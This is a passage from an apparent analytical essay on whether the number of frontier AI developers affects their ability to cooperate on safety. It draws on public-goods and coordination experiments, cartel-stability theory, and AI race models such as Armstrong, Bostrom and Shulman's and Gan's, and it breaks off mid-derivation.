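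Isaac and Walker compared groups of four and ten at returns of 0.30 and 0.75. A higher return led to larger contributions. At the same return, the groups of ten gave at least as much as the groups of four and, if anything, slightly more. Larger groups did worse when the return fell as the group grew.

Critics objected that a group of ten is hardly large. The 1994 study therefore included 87 experiments with 1,908 participants, in groups of up to 100.

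| Return per token | Group sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4, 10, 40 and 100 | No clear difference between sizes |
| 0.30 | 4, 10, 40 and 100 | Groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10 |
| 0.03 | 40 | Contributions fell substantially over the ten rounds |

In the later rounds, groups of a hundred gave between 30 and 40 per cent of their tokens at both of the higher returns. Most of the groups played over several weeks, and in a typical late round 35 to 45 per cent of a large group failed to log in, which the software recorded as giving nothing. Those who did log in must therefore have given roughly half their tokens or more. By the tenth round, nearly 40 per cent of the members of these groups gave nothing and 15 to 20 per cent gave everything.

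Isaac and colleagues suggest that players give in the hope of encouraging others, and that this is less risky in a large group. At a return of 0.30, a player who gives one token breaks even if the others give 2.33 tokens between them. That is 0.78 tokens from each of the other three players in a group of four, but only 0.02 from each of the other ninety-nine in a group of a hundred. At a return of 0.03 in a group of forty, the figure is 0.83, and contributions there declined much as they did in small groups at 0.30. This explanation fits most of the results, but it does not explain why some players still gave in the last round, when giving could no longer encourage anyone.

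Cooperation also declined over time. In two groups of ten that played 40 rounds at a return of 0.30, average contributions fell from 57.5 per cent to 6.8 per cent.

Later evidence is less favourable to large groups. *Cooperation in small groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2015) compared groups of four and eight. The larger groups gave more when the return on contributions was low, but less when it was high. Group size therefore has no single effect, even when small and large groups face the same return.

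These experiments are evidence against the idea that numbers alone ruin cooperation, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI developers would cooperate. Most players were students earning up to three points towards a course grade, though that probably doesn't explain their cooperation, since three groups of forty playing for cash gave even more. A bigger difference is that a developer that spends less on safety can spend more on overtaking its rivals, whereas players could not use the tokens they kept to drive others out of the game.

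### Goods that depend on the weakest contributor

In the token game, every contribution adds to a total. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes other ways contributions can combine. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets the level the smallest contributor provides, as a sea wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. With a best-shot good, everyone gets the level the largest contributor provides.

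Suppose three developers put efforts of 7, 6 and 5 into safety, and a fourth then joins with an effort of 1.

| How efforts combine | Level with three firms | Level after the fourth joins |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 19 |
| Weakest link | 5 | 1 |
| Best shot | 7 | 7 |

Different parts of AI safety fit different rows. Warnings about new threats add up, so a newcomer with even one useful warning helps. Published safety research is close to a best-shot good, because if one company finds a reliable way to control a powerful model, the others can copy it, and a careless newcomer doesn't undo the discovery. Safeguards against misuse are closer to a weakest-link good, because a criminal refused by nine developers' models can turn to the tenth. This applies only if the tenth model is capable enough to help with the crime, so weak safeguards at a firm far behind the frontier may not matter.

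Weakest-link goods should suffer less from free riding than the other kinds. A firm that cuts its effort below everyone else's lowers the level it receives, so it cannot rely on the others' work. With a best-shot good, once one firm has made the largest effort, the others' efforts add nothing. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had players contribute in turn under each rule. As expected, free riding was rarest with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot ones.

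But a group can fail to provide a weakest-link good even when nobody wants to ride free. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had people play what economists call the minimum-effort game. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. In a later version with the same structure, the payoff in dollars was

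0.20 + 0.20*m* − 0.10*e*

where *e* is the player's own effort and *m* is the lowest effort in the group. If everyone chooses 7, each earns $0.90. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.30. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 loses $0.30.

This is the stag hunt from the first section with seven levels instead of two. It has an equilibrium at each level, and everyone prefers the one at level 7. As in the simpler game, the larger the group, the more each player must trust the others before a high choice makes sense.

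Twelve of van Huyck and colleagues' 14 fixed pairs reached the best outcome. In all seven of their groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combines these results with those of similar studies. The table gives the lowest choice in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
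|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) attributes the pattern to the players' uncertainty about what the others would do. One doubtful player is enough to lower the minimum, and the others then lower their choices to match.

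This is the best experimental evidence that increasing a group's size can by itself destroy cooperation. Most of the decline occurred between groups of two and groups of three. If AI safety worked the same way, cooperation would already have been difficult among the three firms that had crossed the compute threshold by the end of 2023, and growth from ten developers to twenty would make little difference.

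Unlike the players, AI developers can talk to one another, within the limits of antitrust law. Talking helps small groups in these games, although Weber notes that large groups found coordination difficult even when they could communicate. Developers may also gain by doing less than their rivals. In the game, a player who drops to 6 while everyone else stays at 7 loses $0.10, whereas a company that skips a test while its rivals keep theirs may win customers. The minimum-effort game therefore describes developers who would prefer to keep a safeguard as long as everyone else did. The leaders who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 described themselves in roughly those terms. If they were actually tempted to defect, the prisoner's dilemma is the better model and assurances would not be enough.

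### Growing a group slowly

Large organizations outside the laboratory often coordinate well, and Weber suspected that this was because most of them started small. To test this, he had five groups play the minimum-effort game with twelve people from the start, and the lowest choice fell to 1 in all five. Another twelve groups began as pairs and grew to twelve people over 22 rounds, nearly always by one person at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew in advance. In nine of these groups, newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. In the other three, newcomers didn't know what had happened before they joined.

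All three groups with uninformed newcomers failed, and their minimum had dropped to 1 by the time they reached eight members. Groups whose newcomers knew the history did better, but their results were uneven. Three of the nine kept a minimum of 7 all the way to twelve members, which no group that started large had done. Three more reached twelve with minimums of 3, 4 and 5, and the remaining three had fallen to 1. The evidence is only suggestive because there were so few groups. When each group is counted once, there is a little under a one-in-ten chance that luck alone would produce a gap this large between the informed groups and those that started at twelve.

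The speed of growth seems to matter too. In a follow-up experiment, Weber let one participant in each of four groups decide when to add members. All four added them too quickly at first, and the minimum fell. Two started again, grew more slowly, and reached twelve members with minimums of 6 and 7. In one of the original groups, players came to expect the minimum to fall by one whenever somebody joined, and some lowered their choices in advance. Similarly, if AI developers expect each new rival to weaken safety, some could reduce their own safety efforts in advance and help cause the decline they expected.

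AI developers meet one of Weber's conditions fairly well, since a newcomer can read the incumbents' published safety policies and see many of their past decisions. They do not meet the condition of slow growth, since the number of firms above the compute threshold more than tripled in 2024. An industry body can admit members gradually, as the Frontier Model Forum has done, but it cannot control who trains a frontier model.

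Large groups can also succeed when players choose their groups. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which bigger groups could earn more, players could leave their group, and groups could merge. Most communities ended up with large groups making high efforts. Small groups formed first and set a norm of full effort, which players who doubted it at first eventually adopted. This works because a player who leaves a group no longer affects the lowest effort in that group. But a developer that leaves a safety agreement can still release a dangerous model, and the remaining firms are as exposed to it as before.

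## Why a standing agreement is harder to keep among many firms

A developer that had agreed to keep a costly safeguard would be tempted to drop it with every new model. Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high or output low. Each member could earn more for a while by undercutting the others, yet some cartels have lasted for decades.

### How patient the firms must be

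A firm that breaks a cartel's agreement gains once and then loses the others' cooperation. Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on the firm's discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values next period's profit relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9, a euro of profit next period is worth 90 cents now.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the lowest discount factor at which keeping faith pays. In their simplest case, *n* firms sell the same product at the same cost, and customers buy from whichever is cheapest. At the agreed price the firms earn a total profit of π each period and split it equally. A firm that always keeps to the agreement can expect

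π/*n* + δπ/*n* + δ²π/*n* + … = π / (*n*(1 − δ))

If it charges slightly less than the others, it takes the whole market and earns π once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if π / (*n*(1 − δ)) is at least π, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

To keep the agreement, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9. With more firms, each earns a smaller share of the agreed profit and can win more customers from its rivals by breaking the agreement.

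The requirement rises more slowly when firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output, and production costs nothing. The firms do best together by producing 1/2 in total, which gives each a profit of 1/(4*n*). If the others keep to their quotas, a cheat's best choice is to produce (*n* + 1)/(4*n*), which earns it (*n* + 1)²/(16*n*²). Once the agreement has collapsed, each firm earns 1/(*n* + 1)². In general, δ must be at least the one-period gain from cheating divided by the difference between the cheat's profit and the profit after the collapse. Here that gives

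δ ≥ (*n* + 1)² / ((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*)

In both formulas, the maximum number of firms that can sustain an agreement depends on the discount factor, δ. When δ is 0.8, for example, an agreement can hold among up to five firms that compete on price, or up to thirteen that compete on quantity.

Both formulas also assume that the firms want the most profitable agreement possible. Ten firms competing on quantity with a discount factor of 0.6 are too impatient to sustain that agreement, which requires 0.75. But they could sustain an agreement to cut output by about two-thirds as much, which would bring them 89 per cent of the extra profit. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that the choice between full collusion and none is specific to their simple price example. As the number of developers grows, an agreement might therefore weaken long before it ends.

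The formulas also assume that the firms divide a fixed profit, and this assumption matters more for AI. Suppose instead that firms repeatedly play the safety-test dilemma from the first section, and any breach leads all of them to cut the test from then on. A firm that cheats gains 1 in the first period and loses 2*n* − 3 in every later one, so it does at least as well by keeping the test if δ is at least 1/(2*n* − 2). This threshold falls as the number of firms rises, because each firm loses more from a collapse when there are more firms.

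| Number of firms | Lowest δ, price competition | Lowest δ, quantity competition | Lowest δ, safety-test dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

Having more firms therefore makes an agreement harder to keep when they are protecting something they must share, such as customers, but can make it easier to keep when they are protecting themselves from a danger that each of them adds to. The second result relies on every firm noticing a single breach and abandoning the test in response, which becomes less plausible as the field grows.

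### Where four are few and six are many

The best-known threshold comes from Selten's *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition* (1973), which assumes that firms can sign binding quotas, so cheating is impossible, but are free to stay out of the negotiations. With the same demand as in the quantity example above, a cartel of all *n* firms gives each member a profit of 1/(4*n*). A firm that stays out while the rest restrict their output earns 1/16. With four firms, each member also earns 1/16, so all four join. With five, each member would earn only 1/20, so each firm would rather let the others form the cartel.

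Selten calculated how often a profitable cartel would form if identical firms each joined with the same probability. One always formed with two, three or four firms, but only 22 per cent of the time with five and about 1 per cent with six. With ten or more, the figure was less than 0.01 per cent. Selten expected the cutoff to vary with costs and demand, so it need not fall between four and six firms outside the model. But the model shows that perfect enforcement would not be enough to hold a large group together if firms could refuse to join.

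Selten's result also depends on the firms being identical. With five firms, a cartel of four would give each member 0.0312 and the outsider 0.0625. Even the members would do slightly better than the 0.0304 that each firm can expect when all five decide at random. Selten ruled out such partial cartels because identical firms have no obvious way to choose which one stays out. AI developers differ greatly in size, so this reason for ruling out a partial agreement is weaker for them.

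The threshold has been even lower in laboratory markets. Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested quantity-setting markets of two to five firms in 2004. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that pairs restricted output more than groups of four did, and that a later team repeated the result. More time does not seem to help larger groups collude. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods, pairs gradually learned to collude, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive. Average output in the four-firm markets stayed above the level expected from firms that were not cooperating at all.

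### What talking adds

The players in most of these markets could not communicate. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, measured the effect of communication. They had 168 students act as firms in groups of two, four, six or eight. In each period everyone chose a price from 0 to 100, and the cheapest firm won all the customers. The groups played first without communicating, then with a minute of typed chat before each decision.

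| Number of firms | Average selling price without talk | Average selling price with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Larger groups did worse whether or not they could talk, but eight firms that could talk did slightly better than two that could not. Groups of four gained the most from talking.

Without talk, even groups of four failed to collude, although in theory six firms could have. After the twentieth period, each game had a five-in-six chance of continuing for another period, which works like a discount factor of 0.83. By the price formula, that is just high enough for six firms to collude. A high enough discount factor makes an agreement possible, but the firms still have to reach it. Many players in the larger groups seem to have tried. In the silent groups of eight, the average asking price was 29, but the average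 selling price was about 1, because one low price was enough to take every customer.

Fonseca and Normann ran six more groups of four that could chat only in the first half, and these groups kept prices fairly high after the chat ended. Their average price in the second half was 67, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked. Repairing a broken agreement was much harder, even with chat. After the selling price fell below 99, pairs returned to 100 in the next period 19 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for groups of eight.

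AI developers can talk to each other, within the limits of competition law, so the results with chat are the better guide to what they could achieve. Those results suggest that coordination declines gradually as the number of firms grows, with no sharp drop at four. Fonseca and Normann warn against reading a "magic" number into their data, because the threshold would change with the rules of the market.

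### How long real cartels last

Studies of real cartels do not show that small ones consistently last longer. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed dozens of cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others survived for decades. In one set of American cases, 52 per cent of the cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of the larger ones. That comparison included only 28 larger cartels, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the other studies that tested the number of members, one found that larger cartels lasted longer, one found the reverse and one found no clear pattern.

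Three studies did find that cartels last longer when their members control more of the market. For AI, this suggests that the number of developers who sign an agreement matters less than how much capability the non-signatories have.

These records are a biased sample. Researchers mostly know about cartels that prosecutors caught or that governments allowed, and a large conspiracy may be easier to catch. Two or three firms may also be able to keep prices high without talking, and Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, argue that such firms have less reason to risk an illegal agreement. The easiest cases of cooperation would then be missing from the data, which would make small groups look less cooperative than they are.

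In the international cartels that Levenstein and Suslow examined, an industry association or a government played a key part whenever there were more than about half a dozen members. Connor (2011) found the same pattern in a larger collection, where cartels with third-party support averaged 15.5 members and those without any known support averaged 4.7. Even with such support, an American beer cartel with more than 500 members had a price war in every year that researchers studied.

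Prices and profits provide further evidence that does not depend on catching firms that collude. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, compared advertising rates at radio stations in American counties with between one and thirteen stations. Rates were about 5 per cent lower where there were twice as many stations, and even that difference could have been due to chance. Across 17 industries, Stigler found that profits rose with concentration only where the sum of squared market shares was above about 0.25, equivalent to four or fewer equal-sized firms. That is close to Selten's threshold, but Stigler did not regard the evidence as strong.

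Levenstein and Suslow found that new competitors and disputes over terms ended more cartels than cheating did. A pause in AI development would be vulnerable to both, because it would give followers time to catch up, and every technical advance could reopen the question of what each developer should give up. Cartels also broke up more often when demand was unpredictable, and one study found that this mattered more than industry structure.

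### Catching a secret breach

Retaliation depends on detecting a breach, which is hard in Stigler's model because a seller cannot see its rivals' prices. It sees only that it has lost some customers, which also happens by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (Carlton and Peltzman, 2010) compares the seller to a gambler who expected to lose 15 rounds out of 50, has lost 20, and must decide whether the die is loaded.

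Stigler calculated how many customers a cheating firm could win before any one rival became suspicious. The table gives his results for a market with 100 customers, 90 per cent of whom normally return to the same seller.

| Number of sellers | Undetected gain from each rival, as a share of average sales | Undetected gain from all rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2% | 4% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 22% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 49% |
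| 20 | 5.5% | 105% |

The amount a cheating firm can take from each rival without arousing suspicion barely changes as the number of rivals grows, so its total gain rises. If nine firms pool their records, the tenth can gain only about 29 per cent without arousing suspicion, compared with 49 per cent if they don't. But one of the nine may also be cheating and could supply false figures.

Firms must be more patient to sustain an agreement when cheating takes longer to detect. If a cheating firm in the price example can keep the whole market for *k* periods before the others react, the lowest discount factor that sustains the agreement is the *k*th root of 1 − 1/*n*. Increasing *k* from one to four raises this minimum from 0.5 to 0.84 for two firms and from 0.9 to 0.97 for ten.

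Firms can also punish an innocent rival. In later economic models that Levenstein and Suslow describe, a fall in demand looks the same as cheating and sets off a price war. Among AI developers, a rival that releases an unexpectedly strong model might have broken a promise to slow down, or might only have found a better training method.

Members of successful cartels mostly invested in monitoring, through regular reports or joint sales offices, and avoided punishing one another. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a later study of cartel duration, found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to fall apart, while those with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to. This is consistent with the theory, in which an effective threat never has to be carried out, but it gives developers a reason to agree on inspection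 before they need it.

### How far AI developers resemble a cartel

Cartel members usually expect to sell the same product for years, whereas some AI developers think one of them may soon gain a lead that nobody can reverse. Suppose a developer values next year's profit at 95 per cent of this year's but also believes the race may end before then, after which it no longer matters who kept the agreement. The developer's discount factor is then 0.95 times the chance that the race continues. With this discount factor, the price formula gives the largest group that could sustain an agreement.

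| Chance that the race ends in a given year | Discount factor | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 20 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 2 |

At 50 per cent, not even two firms could sustain a standing agreement. An agreement also fails if everyone knows the final year in advance. No firm has a reason to cooperate in that year, so none can lose cooperation by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. If cheating once would win the race outright, the contest is a one-shot race, because there is no later period in which to punish the winner.

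Beliefs about when the race will end can also change quickly. *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2002) shows that collusion depends on how much the discount factor varies as well as on its level. A developer that comes to think the end is near may break an agreement it had kept for years, and rivals who expect this may break it first. But an agreement that slowed the race would make an early end less likely, so its members would have more to gain from continuing to cooperate.

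Skipped safety work is harder to see than a price cut. A discount has to attract customers to be worth offering, and customers often tell other sellers about it to get a better deal. When a developer shortens a test, customers may never know, and the only visible sign may be an earlier release, which could have many causes. Stigler thought that firms could extend collusion beyond prices only if they agreed on what was best for them all and could observe one another's compliance. He gave the direction of research as an example of where a common policy is hard to define. An agreement to run a particular test before release is clear enough to check, unlike an agreement to do enough safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-like access, which would help with observation but would not settle how much research is enough.

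Retaliation is also more dangerous among AI developers than among firms that fix prices. A price war costs the firms money but benefits their customers, whereas developers that answered a dropped safeguard by dropping their own would increase the danger to everyone, including themselves. A rival might therefore doubt that they would do it. They could instead penalize only the cheat, perhaps by excluding it from shared warnings about threats. Some shipping companies similarly targeted a single rival by chartering "fighting ships" to compete against its vessels.

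Inequality between the firms can matter more than their number. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a firm with a share *s* of the agreed profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s* to keep to the agreement. In a market split 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the smallest firm needs at least 0.9, the same as each firm in a market of ten equal firms. The larger firms could make the agreement more attractive to the smallest by giving it some of their share.

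This calculation assumes that a tiny firm could serve the whole market as soon as it cheated, but an AI developer would need enough chips to do that. If cheating could at most double a firm's business before the others responded, the required discount factor would be 0.5, regardless of the firm's size or the number of rivals. A shortage of computing power may therefore make agreements easier to keep, at least where the reward for cheating is more customers. The shortage would do less to stop a small developer from cheating to gain a technical lead.

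The last difference is who benefits. A price cartel takes money from its customers, and some of them fight back. Buyers of rayon spread rumours of cheating to provoke it, and drug companies that bought bromine tried to make their own. A safety agreement that lowered the risk of a disaster would give customers and governments a reason to support it. Its members could publish the terms, admit inspectors and ask for legal penalties, so they would not have to rely only on one another's patience. But an agreement to slow down also limits what customers can buy, and Levenstein and Suslow found that sophisticated cartels worked to keep new competitors out. Developers could do the same by writing safety rules that only the largest could afford to follow.

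## What models of an AI race say about adding developers

Developers without a safety agreement must still decide how careful to be. Economists and philosophers have modelled this decision as a race in which each developer can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In some models, each additional developer makes a disaster more likely, while in others it makes the rest more careful. The results depend mainly on what the models assume about developers' knowledge of one another and about how much the winner gains compared with what it would lose in a disaster.

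### A race in which only the winner's precautions count

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

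The parameter *μ* measures how much capability counts relative to skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score, which makes up for the largest possible gap in capability if *μ* is 1, but only a quarter of that gap if *μ* is 4. Teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

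In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*μ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

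*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

Adding teams lowers a team's expected loss from cutting corners on safety but doesn't change its gain. A team with nine rivals gains as much as a team with one, but it would seldom have won anyway, so its own carelessness seldom matters.

When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, the risk is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 50 per cent for two teams, 80 per cent for five and 90 per cent for ten. A team with no rivals would take every precaution, so the risk starts at zero. Most of the increase comes from the first few entrants. The second team adds 50 percentage points, the next three add 30 between them, and the next five add 10.

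These values of *μ* and *e* describe bitter rivals in a contest that a team can easily win by being reckless. If *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 4, the teams take every precaution when there are eight or fewer of them, and with ten teams the risk is 20 per cent.

### How information changes the effect

Teams behave differently when each knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues show that a team with capability *x* then chooses

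*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

or complete safety if *x* is at least *en* − *e* + 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, and weak ones cut corners. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the level at which a team stops cutting corners is 1.5 when there are two teams and 3 when there are five. More rivals therefore lead more teams to take risks. Yet the overall risk falls, from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

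The risk of disaster falls because the most capable team always wins, and the best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two. The risk is the chance that the winner is weak enough to cut corners, multiplied by the average risk that such a winner takes. With two teams, the winner cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5, which happens about 14 per cent of the time, and it then takes an average risk of one in three. With five teams, the winner cuts corners if its capability is below 3, which happens about 24 per cent of the time, but it is usually only just below 3, so the average risk it takes is one in six.

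Adding teams lowers the risk only up to three or four teams, where it is 3.1 per cent. The risk then rises to 12.5 per cent with seven teams and 34 per cent with ten. With ten, every team skimps on safety, however capable it is.

If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader only needs to go fast enough to stay ahead of the second-place team. It chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*. When there are more teams, the second is usually closer behind, so the leader takes more risk.

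| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 10 | 20% | 34% | 44% |

*Risk of disaster with e = 0.5 and μ = 4.*

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build or which methods would work. Developers today can compare their released models on public tests, so they are closer to full information, though they still hide their unreleased work. When capabilities are public, adding teams matters only because it tends to shrink the leader's margin. In the example above, a leader with a margin of 0.5 takes every precaution whether it has one rival or nine, while two evenly matched teams take almost none.

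### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In that model, a team gives up speed to be safe but spends no resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending more on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

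When more firms share the industry's fixed resources, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda says the race becomes riskier as firms try to outpace one another.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, even for the firm that succeeds. Firms keep racing above that size anyway. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

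A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm that builds AGI gains 100 if all goes well, and every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe. If a few careful firms keep the risk at 20 per cent, the winner can expect 80 − 40 = 40. If more firms enter and the risk rises to 40 per cent, the winner can expect 60 − 80 = −20. The winner's expected value turns negative once the risk passes one in three. But at 40 per cent, a firm that lets a rival win faces the same risk with no prize, and can expect −80. It would therefore prefer that nobody build AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so.

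Above the critical size, a firm can therefore want rules that slow everyone, yet race as hard as it can when there are none. The economists suggest this helps explain why some heads of AI companies have called for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development. If so, such calls are weak evidence of how a company will behave without rules.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because each firm can put more into both safety and speed, but above the critical size they raise it. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few firms and reduce it when there are many.

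### A model with two to five laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a similar race, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each laboratory spends 5 per cent of its computing power on safety and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, a laboratory that reaches the second milestone early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

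| Laboratories racing | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

If three laboratories had to follow the common rule that was best for them as a group, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

The three-laboratory row is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would choose to spend 50 per cent. The model's own result is the change from one row to the next, which stops at four laboratories only because they have reached the maximum they are allowed to spend.

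Gan explains the change by asking when a laboratory would accept one more month of delay. It does so only if the month lowers the total danger by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)*w*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *w* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With Gan's figures, this hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month for two laboratories, 8.3 per cent for three and 10.6 per cent for four.

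The first term grows because each laboratory is responsible for only one *N*th of the danger, so it counts less of the benefit of slowing down. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. With three laboratories, the second term accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points. If being early did not help to win the prize, the three laboratories would spend 0.33 per cent of their computing power on capability, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent. Much of the danger in this model therefore comes from how strongly the market rewards a lead, and adding rivals makes that reward more dangerous.

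The result also depends on how the total danger changes with the number of laboratories. In the table, the total is the same for any number of laboratories working at the same pace. If instead each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, the hurdle is 7.5 per cent for two laboratories, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. A fourth or fifth laboratory would then make each one slightly more willing to wait. The total chance of catastrophe still rises with the number of laboratories in all the cases that Gan calculated, up to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong. A fixed danger per laboratory seems more realistic if the main danger is that a laboratory loses control of its own models.

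If every laboratory published its capabilities research immediately, the number of laboratories would no longer affect their pace. No laboratory could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added, so they would choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish later and keep some research private.

According to the Harris account, competitors should slow down too when a firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, their response depends on the number of laboratories and the size of the prize. If one of *N* laboratories slows slightly, the others follow only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a laboratory would be worth without winning it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two laboratories, any prize is large enough. The threshold rises to 3 times that worth with three laboratories, 8 times with four and 15 times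 with five.

A larger sacrifice by one laboratory reduces the risk more, but far less than a common rule would. When one of three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas it would fall to 6 per cent if all three cut their research to the same extent.

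### When another rival makes everyone more careful

Polborn, one of the three economists who wrote the joint paper on AGI, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of developers a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). The paper's opening example is the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In the model, each of *N* players chooses *x*, which is higher the fewer restrictions the player puts on its technology. Above some unknown level of *x*, the technology causes a catastrophe that hits everyone. *F*(*x*) is the probability that a given *x* is above that level.

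Only the highest *x* affects the risk, which makes safety a weakest-link good. If there is no catastrophe, a player's probability of winning is its own *x*^α divided by the sum of everyone's *x*^α. The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. When α is 1, a player with twice its rival's *x* is twice as likely to win, and when α is very large, even a tiny lead almost guarantees a win. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1, so π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe.

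A player that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore loosens its restrictions until it has caught up, and in equilibrium everyone chooses the same level, *x\**. That level lasts only if no player gains by going beyond it. A player that chooses *x* while the others stay at *x\** can expect

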